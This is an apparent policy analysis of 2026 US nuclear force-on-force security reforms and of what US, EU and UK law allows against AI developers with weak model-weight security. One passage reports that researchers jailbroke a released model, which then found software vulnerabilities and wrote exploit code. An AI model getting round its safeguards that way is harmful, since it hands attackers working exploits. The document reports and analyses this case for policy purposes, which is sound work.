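| Who should write the scenarios? | Licensees | Licensees if they wish, with NRC approval | As the staff proposed |

Edwin Lyman, director of nuclear power safety at the advocacy group Union of Concerned Scientists, opposes the decision. In *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (2026), he calls NEI's request "legally dubious". His objections are much more about the test's independence than about the loss of the Green finding.

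The legal question is open to argument. Section 170D does not specify who must run the exercises, and it lets the NRC choose how to mitigate conflicts of interest, so the NRC can argue that careful observation is enough. Lyman can reply that this discretion does not allow the NRC to create a large conflict and leave it in place.

### What now follows a lost exercise

The NRC put the decision into effect in stages. It issued a new inspection procedure, 71130.17, on June 5 (NRC, *Change Notice 26-026*, 2026). The rest of the revised security programme took effect on July 1. On July 21, the NRC marked the old force-on-force procedure "Reference Only" (NRC, *Change Notice 26-034*, 2026).

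The text of procedure 71130.17 does not appear to be public, and neither was its predecessor's, but related documents show fairly clearly what happens to a plant that fails an exercise.

| Consequence | Early 2026 | Since July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary protection for the weakness | Required | Required |
| Critique and correction by the licensee | Required | Required |
| Finding for the loss itself | Automatic Green | None, under the approved policy |
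| Rating for an underlying deficiency | Possible | Possible |
| NRC check on the correction | Part of the re-visit action | Routine inspection, by sample |
| New exercise | Required | No clear public requirement |

Inspectors still have to judge the defence. In its July description of 71130.17, the NRC gives the purpose as verifying that the licensee can protect its target sets, which includes "demonstrating that the strategy works". An inspector would find it hard to do that without considering whether the attackers won, but the agency no longer attaches a formal label and a finding to the result.

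Oddly, the change could make some lost exercises more serious for the licensee. Without the automatic Green, inspectors could assess the blind post at the north door under the general process and rate it White.

Whether they will do so depends on how they read the new policy. King wrote that "other deficiencies would still be assessed", which seems to cover a badly placed post. But he also wrote that the NRC would follow up deficiencies in exercise performance through the licensee's corrective action programme, without issuing violations. A licensee could argue that the blind post is a deficiency in exercise performance because it was found when the guards lost.

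The policy is clearer when nobody is at fault. If the guards followed an approved plan and the attackers found a route that nobody had foreseen, the licensee used to receive a Green finding and now receives none. This change is fairer because a performance deficiency is supposed to be something the licensee could have foreseen and prevented.

### Whether the NRC still has to retest

The old rating procedure required a new NRC exercise after a plant failed one, and the NRC still listed that procedure in the inspection manual's contents on August 28. Taken alone, the listing suggests that the retest is still required.

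Other documents suggest the listing is a leftover. When the NRC reissued its chapter on security ratings on July 9, it described separate processes for general security, fitness for duty at construction sites and cybersecurity, but none for force-on-force exercises. The same chapter still names an office to hear force-on-force appeals, so the agency evidently did not remove all of the old system at once. The retest rule also depends on inspectors calling an exercise "ineffective", a word the Commission has agreed to drop.

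King did expect some repeat inspections. He wrote that the NRC would have to reinspect if problems during a single exercise prevented it from evaluating the plant's defence, because Section 170D requires an evaluation. A plant could therefore face a new exercise if a controller's mistakes spoiled the first one. The same reasoning does not obviously apply to a clear defeat, such as the attackers destroying both pumps, because the NRC would then have evaluated the defence and found it inadequate.

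The NRC can still choose to return. The agency's *Security Inspection Program for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* (2026) provides for special inspections to address emergent security issues and supplemental inspections after a finding above Green. But after a loss with no finding, someone at the NRC has to decide that a retest is worthwhile, whereas the old rule made it automatic.

The timing makes this more important because each plant is due one NRC-run exercise between 2026 and 2028. If a plant loses in 2027 and the NRC does not order a retest, the licensee will run the next scheduled evaluation, around 2030, and the NRC might never again stage its own attack on that plant.

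Ending Green findings does not directly affect the two uranium fuel plants, because they are outside the colour system. The staff intends to pursue similar changes there "where appropriate", in coordination with the plants and Naval Reactors, the government office responsible for the navy's nuclear propulsion.

### The argument from artificial conditions

King's first reason for dropping the finding is that artificial features can skew an exercise. For example, controllers might stop a fight for several minutes to work out who is dead, and a guard who was about to lose his position could use the pause to recover or call for help. In another exercise, the pause might help the attackers. A licensee has some reason to object to a finding that rests on such an event.

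The NRC could already label badly distorted exercises indeterminate. Artificial conditions also help defenders, who know which week the attack will come. Discounting losses because of these conditions would justify discounting wins too, which the NRC has not proposed.

A second exercise would have been a better remedy. King warned that relying on a single exercise could overemphasise the effect of simulations. In the earlier invented example, weak plants lose 40% of their exercises and sound plants lose 3%. If the two exercises are independent, a second one raises the chance that a weak plant loses at least once from 40% to 64%, and the chance that a sound plant does from 3% to about 6%.

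King estimated that the second exercise would take about 32 hours of inspectors' time. Some companies called two NRC exercises a step backwards and an increase in oversight, while others preferred two exercises in one visit to separate inspections. The Commission refused the second exercise, and so kept the less reliable test while removing the consequence of failing it.

The staff is also making the exercises more realistic. The NRC will stop acting out some tactics that are hard to simulate fairly, such as entry through unattended openings (narrow passages that cross a security boundary), and inspectors will assess those routes in other ways. The staff also planned to adopt a scoring system, developed by the industry and modelled on one at the Department of Energy, that limits how many features of the design basis threat a single scenario can combine.

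Both changes could make results more trustworthy, which weakens the case for ignoring a loss, but they could also make exercises easier to win. King conceded that people might think the exercises no longer test the whole threat. That concern is reasonable, because real attackers will not limit themselves to a permitted score. The NRC replies that very complicated scenarios involve more simulation and reveal less about the most likely attacks.

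### The argument from a win-or-lose culture

The staff's other main reason is that the words "effective" and "ineffective" have encouraged licensees to concentrate on winning. If a loss leads to a finding, a licensee has reason to dispute every difficult part of the scenario beforehand and every controller's decision afterwards. NEI and its members told the NRC that removing exercises from the rating process would promote a "more constructive oversight model".

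Jeremy Groom, acting director of the NRC's Office of Nuclear Reactor Regulation, made the same case in Nuclear News' *NRC approves overhaul of FOF inspections, baseline security programs* (2026). He said that without the labels, both sides would think more about what they could gain from an exercise and less about whether "the good guys won".

This argument has some merit. Suppose the attackers in an exercise destroy pump A and the guards stop them a few metres from pump B. A licensee that cares mainly about the result might celebrate, although the simulated attack came close to causing core damage, while one that wants to learn would ask why the attackers got so far. It might even request a harder scenario next time, which it would have little reason to do if losing brought a finding.

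However, licensees could already learn from a narrow win under the old rules, because they had to critique every exercise and inspectors could rate deficiencies that appeared in a successful one. The staff also gave no figures for how many disputes occurred or how many lessons licensees missed because of them. The claim about culture rests on participants' experience, and although they may well be right, outsiders cannot check it.

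The size of the penalty is a problem for both sides. If a Green finding was too mild to influence licensees, removing it should do little harm, but it is also unlikely to have produced such a combative culture. If licensees fought hard to avoid it, it did influence them, and removing it takes away some of the pressure to defend the plant well.

One possible explanation is that licensees disliked losing for reasons that had little to do with the colour of the finding. A defeat is embarrassing, it is included in the classified report to Congress, and under the old procedure it led to another exercise, which took staff and preparation. The retest may have been a more effective penalty than the finding. It also involved no accusation against the licensee, so it avoided much of the unfairness of an automatic finding.

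Dropping the finding would save very little time. King estimated the savings at about two hours of documentation per case. Guards lost eight exercises in the previous eight years, and at that rate the savings would be roughly two hours a year nationwide.

The NRC could also have had inspectors record whether the attackers completed the target set, but wait to decide whether anyone was at fault until they understood the cause. The Commission would then know how often defences fail, and no licensee would receive a finding for bad luck. King instead expected the NRC to revise its annual report to Congress because the agency would no longer make formal outcome determinations. The law still requires that report to describe the results of each evaluation, so the NRC will need another way to tell Congress when a plant's guards lose.

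### Accountability without a finding

King listed as one disadvantage of the staff's proposal that people might see it "as reducing licensee accountability for correcting deficiencies". He described this as a matter of perception, and the staff answered that licensees must still correct any deficiencies an exercise reveals and that the NRC will review the corrections during routine inspections.

Licensees must correct problems, but the checks on whether they do are limited. The NRC's *Security* (2026), the umbrella procedure for its security inspections, calls the licensee's own programme the "primary means" of maintaining security. It provides for periodic inspections of how well that programme works, but these cover only a sample of problems.

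Even a Green finding helped with this. It put the weakness on a formal list that later inspectors could check, and it made a second defeat easier to recognise as a repeat. Inspectors can keep such a record without a finding, and King wrote that they would still document results for follow-up. But a documented result puts less pressure on the licensee than a finding it must answer for.

The staff also relied on Appendix B, which requires licensees to enter weaknesses from exercises in their corrective action programmes. King cited this requirement in February, but in June the NRC proposed dropping it. The finding that might have compensated for the change no longer exists.

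On balance, an automatic finding for every lost exercise was hard to defend, because it treated unlucky and careless licensees alike. The case for dropping the retest as well is much weaker. Nobody in the dispute has argued that a plant is safe just because its licensee did nothing wrong, and only a retest can show directly whether the repaired defence can stop an attack.

### Licensees and their own test

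For now, the NRC and the licensee can share the work of designing an attack. The NRC chooses the target set, the direction of attack and the features of the design basis threat that it wants to test. If the licensee chooses to take part, it turns these into a scenario, a detailed mission for the attackers and instructions for the controllers. The NRC then reviews the result. King expected most, and perhaps all, licensees to choose this arrangement.

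In Nuclear News, Groom argued that having licensees design the exercises will make them more realistic because licensees "know their facilities better than we do". A planner who has worked at a plant for twenty years knows which gate sticks and which camera is blinded by the evening sun. An attack based on that knowledge could be harder to stop than any that a visiting inspector would design.

The same planner could use the same knowledge to avoid the weak points. Suppose the NRC chooses the two pumps as the target and an approach from the north. The licensee could write a mission in which the attackers blow a hole in the wall 30 metres from the north door, in full view of another guard. The scenario would meet the NRC's instructions without testing the blind post. Under King's estimate, two NRC staff would have two days to review and approve the scenarios, and they would have to notice what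 the licensee had left out.

Dropping the finding for losing an exercise gives a licensee less reason to make the test easy, which is the best argument for combining the two reforms. But weaknesses are expensive even when they bring no penalty. If an exercise exposes the blind post, the licensee has to staff a temporary post and perhaps build a permanent one, so it saves money, at least in the short term, if the exercise never finds the problem.

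The staff took some of these risks seriously. The disadvantages King listed include uneven scenario quality and new disputes between the NRC and licensees during scenario development. The prospect of new disputes complicates the argument about culture, because the staff wanted to drop the labels partly to reduce disputes over scenario planning.

The conflict of interest will grow after 2028. The Commission has told its staff to prepare for exercises without the NRC's laser gear or the mock adversary forces it now uses. The NRC says an earlier staff review found that licensees' own laser gear varied too much in safety and capability to use in NRC-led exercises, and that NEI itself preferred to keep using the NRC's gear. If licensees use their own gear, observers will have to know how well it registers hits before they can trust the result.

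In the Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Counter-Terrorism Inspections Weakened as NRC Loses Independence* (2026), Lyman compared the future exercises to professional wrestling. He expects the NRC to watch passively while plant managers stage an event they control. But Groom said the agency would never release all control and would still pick the target. His description fits the current cycle. Whether the NRC will still choose the target after 2028 depends on a plan the staff has not yet had to produce.

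A good observer could reject an easy scenario or question a doubtful kill. But the Commission has asked for cheaper observation, with fewer inspectors and more use of technology. Livermore's experience is also discouraging, because overseers there gave security a perfect rating months before the guards lost an exercise.

### The 1998 cancellation

The industry has proposed running its own exercises before. According to Nuclear News, the NRC began force-on-force inspections in 1991 and at first visited each plant about once every eight years. Lyman reports that by 1998 the NRC had tested 57 of the 68 plants then operating. At 27 of them (47%), the mock attackers caused a simulated meltdown, even though the owners had strengthened security in advance.

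According to Lyman, the embarrassed industry pressed the NRC to end the programme, and the agency did so in the summer of 1998. David Orrik, a former Navy SEAL who led the tests, filed a formal dissent in August that several colleagues endorsed. When senior managers refused to reverse the decision, the dissenters went to the press, and the NRC reinstated the programme while it reviewed how to run it.

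The industry next proposed that plants conduct their own exercises with the NRC observing, much as the Commission has now ordered. Orrik dissented again and called the idea "meaningless NRC rubber-stamping". Lyman believes the agency was about to adopt the proposal when the September 11 attacks made weaker security politically unpopular. Congress wrote the three-year evaluations into law in 2005.

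Lyman opposes the current policy and knew Orrik personally, so this is one side's history. The industry might describe the 1998 tests as unrealistic or badly run. Still, the sequence suggests a danger that people arguing about penalties tend to overlook, which is that a high failure rate can create pressure to abolish the test as well as to improve the defence. Lyman attributes the industry's reaction to embarrassment and does not mention fines, so a softer penalty might not have prevented it. A legal duty to keep testing gives some protection against that pressure, provided the test remains hard enough to fail.

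### What the failure rates show

Plants have done much better in recent years.

| Period | Recorded results | Failure rate |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1998 | 27 of 57 plants failed | 47% of plants |
| 2018 to 2025 | 8 ineffective exercises, between none and two a year | About 1 a year nationwide |
| 2025 | 30 effective, 1 marginal and 2 ineffective exercises | 6% of exercises |

The first figure is for plants and the last is for exercises, so they are not directly comparable. The NRC carried out 18 inspections in 2025, and most included two exercises. If the two losses happened at different sites, 11% of the sites lost at least once. Lyman puts the recent rate at 5% to 10% of plants a year and agrees that performance has improved significantly since the 1990s.

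The fall from 47% to roughly 10% is much too large to be chance, but penalties cannot explain all of it. The penalty did not change between 2018 and 2025, so results from those years are no evidence of what a heavier or lighter one would have done. Comparing them with 1998 does not isolate the penalty's effect either, because nearly everything else changed as well.

After the 2001 attacks, the NRC added security requirements and revised the threat that plants must be able to defeat, and guard forces became stronger. Lyman notes that the revision increased the assumed number of attackers. More guards, better barriers and better training would have reduced losses in exercises even if losing had carried no penalty.

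The exercises changed too. The NRC says it began trying out trained controllers, its own laser gear and scenarios with fewer artificial features in 2002. In 2014 it cut the number of exercises in each inspection from three to two, which gave every plant one fewer chance to fail. Some of these changes probably made the test harder and others made it easier, so a plant that passed in 2025 took a different test from the one that 27 plants failed.

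Advance notice inflates both sets of results. Plants strengthened their security before the early tests, and today's licensees know the schedule and can prepare for weeks. Because plants had notice in both periods, the notice does not readily explain the improvement. But licensees may have become better at preparing for exercises after seven complete inspection cycles, and only some of that preparation would help in a real attack.

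The record therefore leaves open whether findings made plants safer. It does support continued testing, since exercises still expose weaknesses at plants that have been through several rounds.

The 2026 reforms will make the question harder to answer because the NRC has changed the penalty, the scenarios, the number of exercises and the reporting of results within a few months of each other. If security improves or declines, nobody will be able to tell which change was responsible.

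The Commission told its staff to adjust oversight promptly if they saw "significant declines or adverse trends". Such a trend would be hard to see with one exercise per inspection and about 18 inspections a year. If guards lose 5% of exercises, the NRC should expect about one loss a year. If the rate doubles to 10%, it should expect about two, but would still see none in roughly one year in seven. The agency would need several years of consistently recorded results to detect the change, but it has just agreed to stop recording them in their old form.

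## What governments can already do to an AI developer with weak security

The NRC's powers over a nuclear plant come from the licence a company needs to run a reactor. AI developers generally need no licence to train a model, store its weights or sell access to it. A government that wanted to act against a developer with poorly protected weights would have to use other laws, most of which legislators wrote for different purposes.

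A government team would need a developer's consent or a legal right to test whether it could copy the weights of the developer's best model, because breaking into a company's computers is otherwise a crime. If the team found that it could copy them by taking over one contractor's account, what the government could then require would depend on the country.

### The voluntary framework in the United States

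President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), on June 2, 2026. Under the order, the National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies use a classified benchmark to measure how good AI models are at cyberattack and defence. The NSA's director decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Developers can then choose to give the government access to those models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners.

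The order provides for tests of what a model can do, but not of how well its developer guards it. It mentions cybersecurity and insider risk only as conditions on the access that developers give the government. Those conditions most naturally read as protecting a company's model from leaks by officials.

The order also disclaims any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that this leaves a gap if major developers decline to take part. De Mooy's *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* (2026) argues that the government has no statutory authority to make companies hand over their models unless it invokes the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct private industry for national defence.

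In 2023, President Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act to make AI developers report how they protected their model weights. The order did not require a test of those protections, and President Trump rescinded it on January 20, 2025.

Officials finished the new framework in August but showed it only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). A nonprofit sued for the key documents and reached an agreement with the administration in September, but the administration then declined to produce them, The Information reported in *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. The framework may therefore include terms on weight protections that outsiders cannot see. Because the executive order makes participation voluntary, any such terms would bind only developers that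 accept them.

NSPM-11, a separate presidential memorandum that Trump signed on June 5, comes closer to a force-on-force exercise. It gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy and the intelligence agencies 120 days, until October 3, to form partnerships with "willing" companies. According to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, these partnerships can include joint red-team exercises (simulated attacks), shared threat intelligence, help with vetting staff, and better physical and cyber security at data centres.

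Such a joint exercise could reveal the contractor's account. The developer would then decide how to respond, much as a nuclear licensee does after a failed exercise, but no regulation would require it to fix the problem and no inspector would be entitled to check whether it had.

### The order that took two Anthropic models offline

Ten days after signing an order that disclaimed licensing, the administration showed that it could still stop a model. The AI company Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9. Both used the same underlying model, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Fable 5, intended for the general public, had strong safeguards against misuse. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners, who used it to defend computer systems.

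Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the US government and the UK's AI Security Institute had tested Fable's safeguards before the launch. According to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026), a person close to the company told Reuters that the government had approved the release.

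Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak, a way of prompting Fable 5 that got past its safeguards. The model identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. According to an official cited in Axios' *Trump admin blocks foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI* (2026), the government learned of this and tried to get Anthropic to pause the release. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the risk minor and refused to fix it. Anthropic said that other public models could find the same flaws and that the government had given it only verbal evidence.

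At 5:21 pm on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. It required a licence for any export or transfer of either model to any foreign person anywhere, including Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, and threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties". Americans could still use the models, but Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

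Talks followed almost daily. On June 26 Lutnick exempted a list of trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and it blocked the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time. The department lifted the controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored access on July 1, 19 days after the letter. DW reported that Anthropic had agreed, among other things, to detect and address security risks proactively.

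#### Whether weight security played a part

Lutnick's stated reason was that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models' capabilities. The jailbreak prompted the letter. A jailbreak works through the same interface that paying customers use, and the attacker gets answers rather than weights, so even perfect security for Anthropic's weights would not have stopped the Amazon technique.

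*White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (Albergotti, 2026) cites an unnamed source who said officials acted partly because they suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos, which would be a more serious kind of access. Albergotti noted that China might copy the model by distillation, which means training another model on its answers. That would not require the weights either. A single unnamed source is thin evidence, and Anthropic said the White House never raised the matter with it.

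The dispute ended when a better classifier satisfied the government. But a classifier offers no protection once someone has stolen the weights, because the thief can run the model without it. If officials had been worried about how Anthropic stored its weights, they would presumably have asked for a different fix, and none of the published accounts mentions one. Weight security therefore apparently played little or no part in the dispute, although the letters themselves are not fully public.

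#### Using the same power against weak security

The Commerce Department relied on two powers. One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other lets the department inform a company that it needs a licence because an item might reach foreign military intelligence. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) describes such "is-informed" letters as a familiar tool for chip exports to China, but calls the breadth of this letter unprecedented.

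The letter's legal basis is contestable. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the Commerce Department had never before treated an AI model itself as controlled technology. It had advised industry in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Congress is considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests it may not have that power now. A customer with employees in Canada has sued to overturn the letter.

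These objections would be weaker in a case about stolen weights, because a thief who copies weights to a server abroad has moved the technology itself. A January 2025 rule also extended export controls to weights, although the Trump administration has chosen not to enforce it.

Even so, export law is poorly suited to a problem like the contractor's account. It restricts whom a developer may transfer its technology to, but sets no general standard for guarding it. A developer whose weights were stolen would have a good argument that it had exported nothing. The department could still cite the risk of theft as grounds for another letter, then refuse to lift the controls until the developer secured the account. This would put pressure on the developer to fix the weakness without a finding that it had broken any security rule.

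Under the 2018 Act, defying such a letter can lead to criminal fines of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison, as well as civil penalties of $300,000 (before adjustment for inflation) or twice the value of the transaction, whichever is greater.

A letter could also disrupt training by barring foreign employees from working on a model. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it* suggests that a government willing to block models might also prohibit hazardous activities such as fully automating AI development. The US government would probably need another law to do that, because Americans who train a model inside the United States transfer nothing to a foreign person.

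The process also had far fewer procedural protections than the NRC's. A licensee facing a White finding gets a preliminary rating, a chance to respond and an appeal. Anthropic got a letter that took effect immediately and gave no details of the security concern. According to S&P Global (2026), the head of the department's export control bureau later told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the decision or was required to. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe deployments, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

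On June 26 OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to a small group of partners at the government's request, and it waited until July for approval to release the model widely. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) argues that the framework is now voluntary in name only. If so, developers now face something like a licence requirement, but without the parts that make the NRC's system useful for security, such as published duties, inspections and a standard that a defence must meet.

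### State laws

California is the only state with a law in force that expressly covers how large AI developers secure model weights. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on January 1, 2026. The main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. These developers must publish and follow a framework that describes, among other things, how they protect unreleased model weights from theft and tampering.

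SB 53 holds developers to their own promises but sets no minimum level of protection. A developer that promised to review every contractor's access monthly, and didn't, would be in breach, while one that promised much less might comply even if it left the same weak account open. The state has no programme for testing how well developers protect their model weights, so it would have to learn of the problem from a whistleblower, a report or an attack.

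A developer might not have to report a theft of its model weights. Under SB 53, unauthorised access to weights counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury, so stealing the weights and keeping them for later would not meet the definition.

The attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation. That maximum is 0.2% of annual revenue for a developer with $500 million in revenue, and 0.005% for one with $20 billion. The Act does not authorize suspending a model or stopping a training run.

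New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, is similar. Developers must publish their safety practices and report incidents within 72 hours, and fines can reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. That ban was the closest either state came to a shutdown power, but lawmakers dropped it in the final agreement with the governor.

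Federal officials may challenge state AI laws. An order Trump signed in December 2025 lets the attorney general sue states over AI rules that the attorney general considers unconstitutional, according to Orrick's *5 Things to Know About Trump’s AI Executive Order* (2025). The order cannot repeal a state law by itself, since only Congress or a court can displace one.

### Bills in Congress

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would come closest to giving the United States a licensing requirement for advanced AI. Developers of the largest models would have to take part in a Department of Energy testing programme and hand over material on request, including model weights. They could not deploy a model without complying, and a violation would cost at least $1 million a day.

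The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee and has not become law. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

The programme would mainly test for dangers in the models themselves, such as loss of human control or use as a weapon. A developer with weak security could have a harmless model, so the bill is much better suited to finding dangerous models than weak security. It would also give the government a copy of the weights, which would need protecting too.

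A bipartisan House draft, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, takes a lighter approach. Large developers would publish risk frameworks and hire licensed outside auditors to check that they follow the Act's transparency rules, Cybersecurity Dive reported. The draft requires only a study of weight protections, according to the American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act*. For three years, it would also override state laws on frontier model development, which could suspend California's duty before any federal standard replaced it. The sponsors have since introduced the part on audits and transparency as a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*.

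### The European Union

The EU imposes the strongest legal duty. Article 55 of its AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to provide an adequate level of cybersecurity for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries this risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ operations. The Act's preamble refers specifically to model theft and to securing weights.

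The duty has applied since August 2, 2025, but the European Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. Developers have until August 2, 2027 to make older models comply. Before its enforcement powers began, the Commission had to negotiate. On June 1 it confirmed an agreement with Anthropic for access to Mythos, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

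The Commission can now demand documents, and it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 lets it require access to the model through the developer's interface or other technical means, including source code. That wording fits an examination of the model, but it is much less clear that the Commission could order a developer to undergo a simulated break-in. The Commission could argue that a simulated attack is the best way to check compliance with Article 55. A developer could reply that Article 92 provides for access to a model and does not mention attacks on a company's network and staff.

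If the Commission learned about the contractor's account, it could respond in several ways under Article 93:

- It could ask the developer to reduce the risk, if an evaluation had raised a serious and substantiated concern about systemic risk in the EU.
- It could ask the developer to restrict the model, withdraw it from the EU market or recall it.
- It could accept the developer's own commitments and make them binding.

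The Act calls these measures requests, but a developer that ignores one risks a fine. Article 93 also lets the Commission request whatever is needed to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, but oddly not Article 55. To act on weak security, the Commission would apparently have to show a serious systemic risk first or go straight to a fine.

The maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €20 billion could owe €600 million, so here the fine could matter more than the embarrassment.

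These powers apply to models on the EU market. The Commission could keep a model out of Europe, but it has no express power to halt a training run in California. A developer's most valuable weights may also belong to an unreleased model.

#### The Code of Practice

"Adequate" cybersecurity is a vague standard, which a voluntary Code of Practice makes somewhat more specific. Developers that sign the code's safety and security chapter set a "Security Goal" that identifies the attackers their protections should stop, which must include insiders and outside groups not backed by a state. They then protect unreleased weights to that standard and check their protections, for instance through red-teaming. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed. Meta refused, so it has to demonstrate compliance in another way.

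The Security Goal resembles a design basis threat, except that the NRC decides which attackers a nuclear plant must defeat, whereas a signatory initially decides this for itself. It could choose attackers it already knows it can stop, and the European Commission would have to argue that the goal was too low.

The code also improves on the Act's reporting rules. The Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* points out that the Act defines a serious incident only for AI systems, and treats a model as just a component of a system. It is therefore doubtful whether a quiet theft of weights would count. Signatories to the code must report a serious cybersecurity breach, including an outsider copying weights, within five days.

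### The United Kingdom

The UK's AI Security Institute, part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, tests models by agreement with their developers, as it did with Fable 5 in June. It is a capable tester, but Parliament has given it no power to enter a developer's premises, order a repair, impose a fine or otherwise compel anyone. No British statute sets a specific duty to protect model weights.

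British ministers can block a takeover of an AI company or attach conditions to it under the National Security and Investment Act 2021, but a failed security test alone would not trigger that power. The government also introduced the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill in November 2025 to bring large data centres under cybersecurity regulation. That could help protect a British data centre where a developer keeps its model weights, but it would do little to secure a contractor's account at a company that stores its weights in Virginia.

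### Which nuclear consequences are available today

If the test of the contractor's account had happened at a developer that sells its models in all three places, the consequences each government could impose would differ greatly.

| Consequence at a nuclear plant | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compulsory test of the defence | None | Compulsory evaluation of the model, with no clear right to attack the network | None |
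| Immediate temporary protection | By agreement, or under the threat of export controls | On request, after an evaluation raises serious concern | By agreement |
| Fine | Up to $1 million in California, if the developer broke its own framework | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million | None specific to weights |
| Repair and retest | By agreement | Possible through binding commitments | By agreement |
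| Halt to operation | Export controls can block foreign users and, in practice, everyone | Restriction, withdrawal or recall from the EU market | No specific power |

The United States can therefore impose something close to the NRC's most drastic consequence, a shutdown, by taking a model away from hundreds of millions of users within hours. It has no clear authority to impose the mildest consequences. For example, no federal rule requires a developer to disable one contractor's account the same day. Officials may be tempted to use the export letter for problems that a modest order would solve, or to do nothing because the letter seems excessive. The EU has more intermediate options, though the Commission has held its powers for only four months.

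The United States, Britain and the EU do not run compulsory tests of how well developers protect model weights, and no other government has publicly announced one. US or British legislators would have to give testers a right of entry, set a standard for the defence to meet, and require repairs and a retest. The EU already imposes a security duty backed by large fines, so it might need only a clear right to stage a test attack. All three would also need new law to stop a developer from training a model on the grounds that the developer's security was weak.

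For now, a government that wants to test weight protections mostly has to ask the developer to agree. It can also write security terms into its own contracts, as defence departments do with their suppliers, but a developer can decline the contract. A company that volunteers for a red-team exercise and then receives an export letter because of the result is unlikely to volunteer again, and other companies would be less willing to volunteer too. The NRC can penalise a failed exercise without this problem because the licensee has to take part in the next one.

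## Immediate measures when model weights prove reachable

If a developer agrees to a government test and the testers reach the weights of its best model, the developer needs a safeguard like the extra guard post that a nuclear licensee sets up after failing a force-on-force exercise. It also has to find out whether a real thief had already reached the weights.

### How stealing weights differs from sabotaging a reactor

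If saboteurs destroyed pumps A and B, the operators would know almost at once, so while both pumps are running, the licensee can be fairly sure that nobody has yet used the route the mock attackers found. But a thief who copies weights leaves the model working as before, and the developer may notice nothing. According to *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), most advanced persistent threats, which are hacking groups such as those working for states, stay inside a network for years before anyone discovers them.

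A developer also can't take back a complete copy of the weights once a thief has it. A meltdown can't be undone either, but plant operators have some time between losing the pumps and damage to the fuel. RAND counted one leading model, and perhaps a second, that had leaked beyond recovery by 2024. *Securing AI Model Weights* also put the cost of running a model like GPT-4 at well under a cent per word, so a thief would need far less money to use a model than the developer spent training it.

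The same weakness may exist in many places at once. A weak door at a nuclear plant affects only that plant, but *CloakLM* (2026) describes developers serving their models from rented machines, shared data centres and sites in different regions. Every site with a copy of the weights may rely on the same system of accounts and passwords. Some copies may also be outside data centres. In *Security: Datacenter & Model Weight*, a talk published by FAR.AI, the speaker said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' laptops, although this was becoming less common.

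A nuclear licensee cannot move a reactor core out of reach overnight, but a technician at an AI developer can disconnect a storage server in minutes. Doing so within the first hour might interrupt a theft in progress, because model weights are large and take time to copy. One terabyte, a plausible size for a leading model, takes a little over two hours to copy at one gigabit per second and about 13 minutes at ten gigabits per second.

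### Emergency directives as a precedent

The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) already issues emergency directives that require civilian federal agencies to put a barrier in place quickly and search for intruders.

In January 2024, hackers were exploiting flaws in two products from the software company Ivanti that control access to an organisation's network. CISA (2024) first told agencies to apply temporary fixes, report signs of a break-in and remove any product that hackers had compromised. It also gave them 48 hours to install each update once Ivanti released it. Twelve days later, on January 31, it ordered them to disconnect every affected product, compromised or not. CISA's *Supplemental Direction V1* set these terms:

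| Deadline | What agencies had to do |
|---|---|
| 11:59 pm, February 2 | Disconnect the products, and keep searching connected systems for intruders |
| 11:59 pm, February 5 | Report progress to CISA |
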